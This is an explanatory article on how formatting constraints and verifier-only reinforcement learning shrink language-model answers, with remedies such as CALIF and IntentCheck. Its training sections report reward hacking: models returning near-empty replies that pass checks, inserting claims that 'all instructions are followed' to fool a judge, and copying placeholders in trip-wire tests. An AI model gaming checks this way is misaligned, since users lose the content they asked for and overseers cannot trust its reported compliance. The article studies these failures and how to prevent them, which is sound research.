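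| The word "the" | 92.5% | −24% | 99.2% | −51% |
| Linking words ("however", "therefore") | 98.3% | −23% | 91.7% | −37% |
| Commas and colons | 98.3% | −32% | 96.7% | −71% |
| Commas and lists | 95.8% | −27% | 100% | −51% |
| Average | 93.7% | −26% | 95.6% | −48% |

On a benchmark that checked only for commas, Qwen would score 97.5% in the first row. But GPT-4o's average rating of Qwen's answers fell from 8.97 to 2.60. The rating from a second judge, GPT-4o mini, fell a little less, from 9.07 to 3.55, a drop of 61%.

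The semicolon ban produced the strangest results. Most explanations need few or no semicolons, so banning them should barely affect quality, yet both models gave much poorer answers.

All seven models' responses became less comprehensive, by 14% to 48% on average, depending on the model and the judge. Larger models didn't always lose less, since Llama 3.3 70B lost 35% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 26%. GPT-4o mini, the only closed model, lost 31%. The paper gives satisfaction rates only for the two models in the table, so it is less certain that the other five followed the bans.

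A 31% drop in a rating doesn't mean that 31% of the facts are missing. Because the scale starts at 1, even a worthless answer's rating could drop by only about 89%.

Few users ban commas, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested four instructions that companies might give. Asking for a professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 13% for Llama and 20% for Qwen, and asking for cautious wording ("may", "evidence suggests") reduced it by about 26% for both. Asking for plain language reduced it more, but some of that loss is intended, because simple words leave less room for technical detail. The fourth instruction was to skip openers such as "Certainly!" and start with the answer. It reduced Qwen's comprehensiveness by 40% and its average length from 448 words to 113, although it applies only to the first sentence.

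### Were the answers only shorter?

Chatbots often pad their answers, so a shorter answer could contain the same information. With the comma ban, Llama's average answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297, and some of the missing text was surely padding.

To measure how much content was lost, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o break each unconstrained answer into 11 to 20 claims and check which of them the constrained answer conveyed, even if reworded. They did this for eight questions, all eight bans and three models. On average, the constrained answers conveyed 49.8% of the claims and were 49.0% as long as the unconstrained ones. If the models had cut only padding, the constrained answers should have kept far more of the claims.

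But this test doesn't control for ordinary variation between answers, and the results under the list ban suggest that this variation is large. Under that ban, Mistral 7B's answers were slightly longer than its baselines (105.5% of the length), and the two judges rated them about as comprehensive (+5% and −3%), yet they contained only 59% of the baseline claims. The model seems to have written equally full answers with partly different content. If two unconstrained answers also share only about 60% of their claims, the average loss across all the bans is closer to a sixth than to a half.

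The loss would then be smallest for Llama. Its comma-free answers kept 52% of their length and 55% of the claims, while its list-free answers kept 92% of their length and 59% of the claims. Cutting the length nearly in half cost only four points, about what the padding explanation predicts. Qwen is different, because its average of 38% is well below the 56% that survived its own list ban. (Each of the figures for a single ban comes from only eight questions, so small differences could be chance.)

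The human ratings are better evidence of lost content. Ten people with graduate-level training in science or engineering compared 960 pairs of answers without knowing which answer had a constraint or what the constraints were. They rated each answer on six criteria.

| Criterion | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of key points | −14.3% | −22.5% | −41.4% |
| Comprehensiveness | −17.4% | −27.0% | −46.9% |
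| Helpfulness | −17.1% | −27.4% | −43.7% |
| Correctness | −6.0% | −11.2% | −21.8% |
| Conciseness | −5.5% | −14.7% | −27.3% |
| Readability | −8.5% | −15.1% | −31.5% |

The raters found the answers less concise and much less helpful. If the answers had lost only padding, the raters should have found them more concise and about as helpful. The conciseness result is weaker evidence, since raters were instructed to treat a short answer with little content as "empty, not concise". But the drops in coverage and helpfulness are hard to explain without some loss of content, even for Llama.

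The paper reports that information criteria fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as surface criteria (conciseness and readability). The average for information criteria leaves out correctness, which the paper lists as one of them. With correctness included, they still fell 1.3 to 2.0 times as much as surface criteria.

*Beyond Truncation* (2026) proposes a further test for methods that shorten text. The test cuts the original answer to the same length as the shortened one and compares their content. A method counts as removing verbosity only if its output retains more content than the cut version. For the comma ban, this would show whether Llama's 297-token answer is a good summary or no better than the first 297 tokens of the full answer. The cut version would have an unfair advantage if the claims used for scoring came from the full answer, so an independent rubric would be fairest.

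### Why the answers shrink

To test whether the models can write a full explanation without commas, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had three models answer freely and then rewrite their answers to obey the ban. They used ten questions and two bans, one on commas and one on the word "the".

| Model | Length kept with the ban in the question | Length kept after a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
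| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

In one example, Qwen explained vaccines in 402 words with no words banned, in 55 words when it had to avoid "the", and in 323 words when it rewrote its first answer. The rewrite kept the original seven steps and didn't use "the" in any of them.

These models can produce long text that obeys the bans, at least when they have a draft to work from. Qwen had more trouble with commas, and its rewrites recovered only 40% of the original length. The test measures only length, so a long rewrite may still omit facts. The rewriting prompt also told the model to stay comprehensive, which the original prompt didn't. Some of the recovery may come from that instruction rather than the extra step, and adding the same words to the one-step prompt would have shown whether it did.

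Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe the problem as a "planning failure", in which the model settles on a short answer before it starts writing. As evidence, they fitted a linear formula, or probe, to each model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe predicted the length of the answer with an *R*² of 0.51 to 0.94 across five models (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). It worked best on the models that lost the most content.

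This shows that information about length is present before the first word, but not that the model has made a plan. The probe's data mixed prompts with and without bans, and those with bans led to short answers, so a probe that only detected the ban would predict length quite well. Such a probe would also do best on the models whose answers shrank most, which matches the results. For Qwen, the *R*² was already 0.77 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. Predicting which of 40 comma-free answers will be shortest would be a fairer test.

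Before instruction tuning, the base versions of these models responded differently to the eight bans. On average, base Llama lost 8%, base Mistral lost 11% and base Qwen gained 7%. After tuning, Qwen lost 48% and Mistral lost 17%, so the difference between base and tuned models is large for Qwen but small for Mistral.

The averages also obscure some large losses. With "the" banned, base Llama lost 23% and tuned Llama 24%, so tuning can't explain that loss. Base Llama's average loss looks small partly because the list ban improved its answers. Base models also had more room for improvement because their ratings started at about 6, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues give no satisfaction rates for the base models, so a stable rating under the comma ban could mean that a model ignored the ban and therefore didn't shorten its answers.

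The evidence suggests that instruction tuning makes the losses larger and more consistent, most clearly for Qwen. The paper's explanation is that tuning teaches a model a few templates for good answers, with headings, lists and a friendly opener, and that when a ban disturbs the template, the model gives a brief reply instead. The result for "Certainly!" fits this explanation, but none of these tests examines the training itself.

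### Judging answers alone or side by side

The measured loss depends heavily on whether the judge scores answers individually or side by side. When GPT-4o mini scored Llama's answers one at a time, the bans lowered the average score by 3.5%. When it scored each constrained answer next to the baseline, the drop was 23.4%. For the list ban, the measured loss was zero with individual scoring and 12.9% with side-by-side scoring.

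A judge that sees only one response has no other answer to compare it with, so it may overlook missing content. For instance, a short explanation of gradient descent can be clear and accurate but leave out the example or practical advice that a longer answer would have included.

The two judging methods also differed in their criteria and instructions. In isolation, the judge rated informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, which the paper combines into one score, though clarity needn't fall when an answer gets shorter. Side by side, the judge rated comprehensiveness and usefulness, and its prompt included the instruction to "be discriminating, use the full scale". The prompt also listed "structured explanation" as part of comprehensiveness, which puts an answer that isn't allowed to use lists at a disadvantage. So the sevenfold gap can't all come from seeing the second answer. Running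 both methods with the same criteria and scale would show how much of the gap comes from the comparison itself.

Side-by-side judging may also exaggerate differences between answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and rewrote the losing one in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of side-by-side verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. Wordiness alone had the same effect. In another test, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, judges called a tie in 2–7% of side-by-side comparisons but gave equal separate scores 85–93% of the time.

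*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found something similar with GPT-4o mini, one of the judges in the comma experiment. It often picked a winner between two good answers whose separate scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average. When it judged the same pair repeatedly, 13% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict.

These findings are a good reason to distrust win rates, such as the 97.5% of comparisons that Llama's baseline won. They matter less for the drop in ratings, because Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had the judge score both answers as well as name a winner. Random choices between equally good answers would also have given the baseline only about half of the wins.

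A judge's preference for long answers could produce such a one-sided result. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), some models favor longer answers even when the extra text is filler, while GPT-4o is almost neutral and Claude slightly prefers shorter ones. In the comma experiment, the measured losses were at least as large when GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge as when GPT-4o mini was.

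The human raters agreed closely with the judge models, but they too saw the answers side by side, so any tendency to mark down the weaker of two answers would affect both groups. It is therefore fairly certain that content was lost, but the true size of the loss probably lies between the two methods' figures.

Both methods treat the baseline as a good answer. If it is longer than the user wanted, a judge who rewards thoroughness will count sensible cuts as a loss.

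### Current frontier models

Most of the seven models in the comma experiment are small, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026. A more recent paper, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, compares frontier models' answers to IFBench requests with and without the constraint. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 10, seeing one answer at a time.

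All the models in this comparison got high ratings for the request alone and lower ratings with the constraint added. The models with the highest satisfaction rates tended to have the largest drops. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered the request alone with a substantial explanation that scored 9.33. When the answer had to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the verifier and scored 2.00.

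An isolated judge can evidently notice when an answer has almost no content, but it is more likely to miss a moderate loss that still leaves a decent short answer.

Better models therefore still have this problem, but the size of these drops is weak evidence about the effect of comma bans. IFBench's constraints are deliberately unusual, and some are much harder than a comma ban to combine with a good answer. Training on verifiers may also have affected these models in ways it didn't affect the older ones.

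### Accuracy lost to output formats

Researchers have studied a related loss for longer, in which a model solves fewer problems when it has to answer in a format such as JSON. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the format tax as performance without a required format minus performance with it. They tested ten models on math, science and logic problems in four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). The table shows the average change in accuracy for some of them, in percentage points.

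| Model | Accuracy without a format | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open models lost accuracy on average, while the three newer closed models lost none when the prompt merely requested a format. GPT-5.4 nano did badly when software enforced formats other than JSON. In XML, its math accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The output was valid XML, so it would have passed a format check.

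For the open models, enforcing the format raised the share of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Both accuracy figures were below the 61.5% that the models reached without a format.

As in the comma experiment, working in two steps helped. When models answered freely and then reformatted the answer, their accuracy was 6.8 points higher on average than when they did both in one step. The losses under the comma ban are drops in a rating, while the losses here are drops in correct answers, so the two can't be compared directly.

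Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to asking for a format. In a direct comparison, asking lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered them by only 1.6 more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite. On 200 school-level math problems, asking three models for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The difficulty of the problems probably explains part of the disagreement. On the competition problems that Lee and colleagues used, asking for JSON without enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 9.1 points. The cause seems to vary with the model and the task, so neither result is a general rule.

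*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) also found that the effect of JSON depends on difficulty. On easy math, JSON changed the accuracy of four models by at most 4 points. On hard math, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens before it finished. GPT-4o mini fell by 28 points even with four times the token limit.

Haiku's loss looks inconsistent with the table above, where the same model lost nothing. The results probably differ because Fan required a long list of fields, including a description of the problem and a check of each step. A JSON constraint can be trivial or demanding. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 60% with free text, 51% when the prompt asked only for valid JSON, and 34% when it required the long list of fields.

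Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model Fan tested, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition math. The difference is seven problems out of 133, too few to prove that frontier models are affected.

### Constraints that the answer already met

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a constraint can do harm even when it doesn't require a different answer. They collected math, question-answering and programming tasks that a model had already solved. From each correct answer they extracted five constraints, such as its length, its method or a word it contained, and gave the model the same task with these constraints added. The model's first answer already met all five, so unlike a comma ban, they didn't require it to change anything.

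Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved only 91.4% of the tasks, while GLM-Z1-32B solved 64.9%. GPT-4.1 mini met 90.9% of the constraints in IFEval but solved only 50.8% of the programming tasks it had solved before.

Some of this loss is unrelated to the constraints, because the model had already solved every task and a second attempt could only match the first result or fall short of it. As a control on the math tasks, Qi and colleagues reworded the instructions to make them as long as the constrained versions, without adding constraints. The six models in this control solved 93–98% of the tasks with the longer wording and 87–91% with the constraints. By that measure, about half of the loss on math came from the constraints. The programming losses are much larger, but without the same control it is unclear how much of them the constraints caused.

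A separate math test required each answer to include a set of 1 to 16 keywords from the model's earlier solution. On average across eight models, the answers satisfied more than 94% of the keyword constraints, but only 84% of the answers solved the problem.

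## Training models on constraint checks alone

The losses described so far appear when someone adds a constraint to a prompt, and training can make them larger. Developers use verifiers both to grade finished models and to score answers during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score covers only the constraints, the rest of the answer can get worse without lowering the score.

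### How a verifier becomes a reward

Pyatkin and colleagues introduced one such method, IF-RLVR (short for instruction following and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), together with IFBench. To build a training prompt, they took a request from an existing dataset and added one to six constraints that a program can check. Some constraints came from IFEval and others from 29 new types, which don't overlap with the 58 types in IFBench.

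For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses (16 in the experiments), and the verifiers check each one. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of constraints that a response passes, which is its per-constraint satisfaction rate. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average and makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

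Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of how vaccines work, in under 100 words and without commas, and the model writes four responses.

| Response | Constraints passed | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation, 90 words, no commas | 2 of 2 | 1 | +0.375 |
| "Vaccines work well." | 2 of 2 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Good explanation, 90 words, one comma | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
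| Good explanation, 200 words, many commas | 0 of 2 | 0 | −0.625 |

When the only check is whether an answer avoids commas, training reinforces an empty answer as strongly as the best one and makes a good explanation with a single comma less likely. Short answers will probably also pass more often, since every extra sentence is another chance to use a comma.

Some developers use a stricter reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from Ai2, describes a reward of 1 for a response that meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. This changes which responses score highest, but the reward still doesn't measure what they leave out.

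### Higher scores, weaker answers

Pyatkin and colleagues applied their method to Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already had ordinary chat training. They also tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests in which a judge model compares each answer with another model's. The score is the share of these comparisons that the tested model wins.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
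|---|---|---|---|
| Before verifier training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| After verifier training | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |

The model improved on IFBench, even though it had never trained on those constraints. Its score on constraints about individual words, such as using only words of certain lengths, rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Its scores for math and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points.

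The model lost more than a third of its original AlpacaEval score, though the paper describes the harm as slight. AlpacaEval does not test checkable constraints, so the drop suggests that the model had become worse at answering even when it had no formatting rule to follow.

When GPT-4.1 rated answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts without considering the constraints, it rated those written before the training higher. One prompt from the paper is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and the answer must have at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted phrases. The trained model produced a long but empty answer by repeating the keywords in bold, so requiring a minimum length does not prevent empty answers.

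IFBench can't detect this problem, because its score has the same gap as the reward.

### What the frontier comparison can and can't prove

Among the frontier models compared earlier, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", those with higher satisfaction rates tended to give lower-quality responses. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* links this pattern to training, since it tended to appear in models whose developers used reinforcement learning for instruction following.

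But the pattern could arise without such training. One IFBench constraint requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. A model almost certainly can't write a good summary unless it ignores this rule. If a benchmark has enough rules like that, the models that follow them more often will get lower ratings for that reason alone. The models also differ in size, training data and much else, so a correlation between their scores is weak evidence about the cause.

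### The same models before and after

The paper's own training runs are better evidence, because they compare each model with the same model before training. The researchers applied IF-RLVR to five set-ups: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking, and Tülu 3 8B. On average, the satisfaction rate on IFBench (with loose checking) rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in all five set-ups. The researchers repeated the evaluations three times but apparently trained each model only once, so the sizes of the changes are less certain than their direction.

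In non-thinking mode, Qwen3-1.7B's answers shrank from 485 tokens to 152. In one example, a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points.

| | Answer | Constraint | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Defines all four terms, without the "!?!?" marks | Fail | 5 |
| After training | Lists the four terms after "!?!?" marks, with no definitions | Pass | 1 |

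If the original definitions were correct, completeness, scored at one point per definition, would have fallen from 100% to zero while the satisfaction rate rose from zero to 100%.

Hard constraints explain at most part of the decline. On prompts where a model failed the constraint before training and passed it afterward, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points, and some of that drop may have been unavoidable if the model was to obey the constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both times, even though it had already written better answers that obeyed the constraint. For example, one user asked what a piece of code does and limited how often any word could appear. The original answer explained the code, obeyed the limit and scored 7. After training, the model answered only "config", which also obeyed the limit but scored 1.

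Results for the public Olmo 3 models are more mixed. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* compares three of them before and after reinforcement learning and finds that satisfaction rose and quality fell on IFBench in all three. Some scores in the *Olmo 3* paper don't fit that pattern.

| Model | IFBench, before → after | AlpacaEval 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
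| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 29.3% → 32.3% | 43.3% → 40.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 36.3% → 39.7% | 69.7% → 59.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 28.3% → 41.6% | 50.6% → 52.1% |

The 7B Think model gained the most on IFBench and still improved slightly on AlpacaEval. These results don't isolate the effect of the verifier reward, because constraint prompts made up only 22% of the Instruct training prompts and 29% of the Think ones. The rest were math, code and general chat, and a judge model rewarded good chat answers. The Olmo team found that training on IFEval constraints alone raised IFEval scores and lowered AlpacaEval scores, while training on the mixture kept both high. They credit the judge's reward for this, although it evidently didn't prevent the 10-point loss in the 32B Instruct model.

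### Did completeness fall, or only quality?

Response quality is broader than completeness. The judge's prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and only depth is mainly about coverage, so a rating could also fall because an answer became dull or wrong. The examples and the shorter answers make omission the most likely cause in many cases, but nobody counted the missing points.

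The same prompt also tells the judge to consider how well the response "conforms to the constraints", even though the aim is to rate it as an answer to the request alone. If the judge doesn't see the constraint, a compliant answer may look strange for no reason. An explanation with an emoji after every sentence could lose points for a style that the user demanded. (If the judge did see the constraint, the trained models should have gained points for obeying it, and the true loss in the rest of the answer would be larger than measured.)

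Three of the 58 constraint types in IFBench, all copying tasks, have the model copy text instead of answering the prompt. One reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests", and a model that obeys it deserves full marks but will get a very low quality rating. If these types make up a similar share of the prompts, they could account for at most about 0.5 points of the measured 1.55-point drop in the average rating, even if every affected answer fell from 10 to 1.

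ComplexBench, another benchmark in the paper, avoids some of these problems by asking a judge separate questions about each answer. Its utility score, which covers usefulness and factual accuracy, fell in all five set-ups after verifier training. The drops ranged from 0.7 points, for Qwen3-4B with thinking, to 10.2 points. The utility score doesn't measure completeness either, but its fall is consistent with the evidence above.

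Training on constraints also didn't carry over well to more natural instructions. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote prompts with at least six instructions each and a rubric for every prompt. The five models satisfied the whole rubric on an average of 28.3% of these prompts before verifier training and 27.6% afterward, although their IFBench scores had risen by 18 points.

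### CALIF: a likelihood check on the answer

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* also proposes a remedy, called CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following). It starts from Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a response. The probability of the response, given both the request and the constraints, is

*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) ÷ *p*(*c* | *x*)

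The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximizes

log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The first term is high if the response meets the constraints, which the verifier checks. The second term is high if the response would be a likely answer to the request alone. IF-RLVR leaves out the second term.

The second term is estimated by the response's log-likelihood, which is the average log probability that the original model assigns to each token of the response when given the request without the constraints. Qwen3-1.7B's answers averaged −1.50 before training, or a typical probability of 22% per token. After IF-RLVR, they averaged −5.91, or about 0.3% per token. For example, "config" is a very unlikely reply to a request to explain some code.

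The averaging departs from Bayes' rule, which uses the total. A total would favor very short answers, because every token lowers it. At −1.5 per token, a 100-token explanation totals −150, while an extremely unlikely one-word reply could total only −10. So the derivation shows what kind of information is missing from the reward, but it doesn't by itself lead to CALIF.

When the reward for Qwen3-1.7B included a bonus that grew with likelihood, the model's log-likelihood rose to −0.68, but quality dropped to 1.91, even lower than with IF-RLVR. The answers grew to 1,677 tokens on average and became repetitive, since a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict.

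CALIF therefore rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest one. Before training, the original model writes two reference answers for each prompt, one with the constraints and one without them. The researchers score both as answers to the request alone. The constrained answer's score, ℓ₀, measures how well the original model kept to the request under the constraints, and ℓ₁ is the score of its natural, unconstrained answer. ℓ₀ is normally lower than ℓ₁, and the two scores divide responses into three regions.

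| Log-likelihood of the response | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | Verifier reward only | Gives no bonus to answers that may neglect the request |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | Verifier reward + 0.1, if at least one constraint passes | Favors answers that obey and still fit the request |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 | Discourages repetitive, predictable text |

If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, there is no bonus. Responses up to ℓ₁ keep the verifier reward, and the rest get zero.

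The bonus is small. With two constraints, an empty answer that passes both still gets 1, while a good answer that passes only one gets 0.6. The bonus matters most when several responses to a prompt pass the same number of constraints. They get the same verifier reward, so the bonus determines which ones become more likely.

Tests on Qwen3-1.7B show that both limits are necessary.

| Training reward | Satisfaction rate | Quality | Log-likelihood | Tokens |
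|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only (IF-RLVR) | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier + direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Across all five set-ups, CALIF averaged a satisfaction rate of 34.64% and a quality of 4.59. It kept quality at its original level of about 4.5 but achieved less than half of IF-RLVR's gain in satisfaction. A judge comparing the two methods' answers side by side preferred CALIF's in 1,065 of 1,500 cases and IF-RLVR's in 222, with the rest tied. On the AdvancedIF prompts, CALIF raised the average share of fully satisfied rubrics to 31.8%, above both the original models and IF-RLVR.

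Among prompts that went from fail to pass, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and 2.05 with IF-RLVR. This comparison somewhat favors CALIF because IF-RLVR fixed more prompts, probably including more of the hard ones where any compliant answer would be poor. More convincing evidence that CALIF preserves quality is that its average quality change was +0.01 on prompts that passed both before and after training.

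A simpler remedy would be a stronger KL penalty, a standard part of this training that lowers a model's score as it moves away from its starting point. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left the satisfaction rate at 23.0%, less than one percentage point above its starting value. CALIF has an advantage because its restriction applies only to how well the answer fits the request, not to every change in the model's behavior.

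Likelihood measures what the original model tends to write, not what is true or complete, so a fluent answer can earn the bonus even if it contains a mistake that model often makes. The upper limit also ties training to the original model's usual outputs, which is reasonable if that model already answers the request well and less so if it doesn't.

### Putting a judge in the reward

A second model can also assess responses during training. Pyatkin and colleagues tried this with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. If a response passed at least one constraint, they added 1 to its reward when the reward model's score was above a threshold, and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. Trained this way, Tülu 3 8B scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval, close to its original 33.5%, but 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% from the verifier reward alone. The training was probably also shorter,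 which may explain part of the smaller gain on IFBench.

The CALIF experiments include a similar comparison, with a judge model deciding which responses get the 0.1 bonus.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B, satisfaction | Tülu 3 8B, quality | Qwen3-4B with thinking, satisfaction | Qwen3-4B with thinking, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| The original model as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 | 39.3% | 5.23 |
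| A stronger model as judge | 26.9% | 5.43 | 41.0% | 5.32 |

Training with the stronger judge gave the best quality for both models, and CALIF gave the highest satisfaction rate. Some of the judge's advantage may be artificial, because the evaluation used the same judging prompt as training. CALIF takes less compute because it needs no separate judge model.

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes the judge's approval a requirement for any reward instead of a bonus. In its IntentCheck, a judge model identifies the user's intent and checks whether the response fulfils it. The reward is 1 only if the response passes both this check and all the constraint checks. An answer like "config" should therefore get nothing, whereas CALIF would still give it the full verifier reward. Training with this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 72.6% to 83.7%, while its average on 12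 tests of general ability stayed at about 67%. That average fell by more than 2 points when the 7B model was used as its own judge, so the method depends on a good judge.

The judge can also check some of the constraints. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check style and content. When they trained an earlier version of Tülu 3 this way, its IFEval score rose from 68.4% to 84.5% and its AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9% to 22.0%. With the same training, a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained nearly 16 points on IFEval but lost about one on AlpacaEval.

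Training on constraints therefore doesn't have to make answers worse. The large AlpacaEval gain is partly due to a low starting point, but the choice of constraints may also have helped. Peng and colleagues derived them from existing answers to the same requests, and about 78% needed a judge. An empty response can't meet constraints that require it to match the content of a real answer.

Judges can also be misled. When He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with rubrics and a judge, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which led the judge to give them high rewards. They trained a better judge on human verdicts and added two criteria to every rubric. One prohibits such claims. The other requires a "complete response", meaning only that the last sentence isn't cut off, so a response can meet it and still omit half of what the user wanted.

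A model can learn to exploit any check in its reward, so Guo and colleagues also kept one test out of the reward. This test uses "trip wires", prompts that give a model an easy way to cheat. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>, and a program checks whether the model copies the placeholder. IntentCheck cut the cheating rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, while training with only programmatic checks raised it to as high as 65.74%. A model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any model trained with it, but cheated often. The trip wires detect only four known tricks (copied placeholders, dummy lists, repetition and copied section markers), so they would miss a one-word answer like "config".

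## Why report both, and whether one combined score would do

The case for reporting both scores rests on four claims.

1. Users need answers that obey the constraints and also contain what they asked for.
2. Neither score predicts the other well enough to replace it.
3. A low satisfaction rate and low completeness need different repairs.
4. If a benchmark reports only one score, developers will raise that score at the expense of the other.

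Each claim has exceptions. Even if all four were true, one combined score might still do the job of two.

### What users need

Completeness matters even when a constraint must almost never be broken. Suppose a court forbids a newspaper to name a witness. An article that names her is unusable, however thorough it is, but a blank page would satisfy the order, and so would an article that leaves out most of the trial. Among the models that almost never name her, the editor needs the one that reports the trial most fully.

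For other tasks, omissions are the harmful errors. A pharmacist checking which of a patient's 12 medicines interact needs to find every dangerous pair. A program that flagged all 66 possible pairs would be 100% complete but useless, because the pharmacist can tolerate some false alarms but not 60.

When one kind of failure does more harm than the other, that is therefore a reason to set a minimum for one score and compare models on the other. It also makes averages less useful. At a satisfaction rate of 99%, one article in 100 names the witness. Even a model with no violations in 300 test articles could have a true violation rate of about 1%.

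Some users need only one of the two measures. Someone who wants a single 1970s novel to read on holiday loses nothing if the list omits the other seven. But the designers of a public benchmark don't know who will read the results, and some readers, like the librarian with her bibliography, may need both.

### How well one score predicts the other

If good models did well on both measures and bad models on neither, one score would be enough to choose a model. This is sometimes nearly true. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which are models that search the web in many steps, on 72 survey articles about language models. Given only the topic of each survey, the agents had to find the papers it cited, 3,815 in all. Among the seven agents in the original test, recall and precision had a rank correlation of 0.79. OpenAI's o3 had 20.9% recall and 29.3% precision,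 while ByteDance's Doubao had 3.2% and 3.8%. With differences that large, either score gives roughly the right ranking.

The pattern changed when they tested three newer agents.

| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (original test) | 35 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 66 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 23.8% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
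| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 25.1% | 8.0% | 12.1% |

The three newer agents rank in opposite order on recall and precision. The average survey has 53 papers to find. By these figures, o3 listed 35 titles and found about 11 of the papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol listed 94 titles and found 12 or 13, so the 59 extra titles added only one or two correct papers. Since o3, recall has risen steadily while precision has fallen, and a report that gave only one of the two measures would show only the improvement or only the decline.

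The decline is probably smaller than it looks. The reference lists contain only papers from before each survey's publication, but precision is calculated over everything an agent listed, so a relevant newer paper is marked wrong. Agents tested later have more such papers to find. The newer agents also got a reworded topic and an instruction not to copy existing surveys, so comparing them with o3 is less exact than comparing the three with each other.

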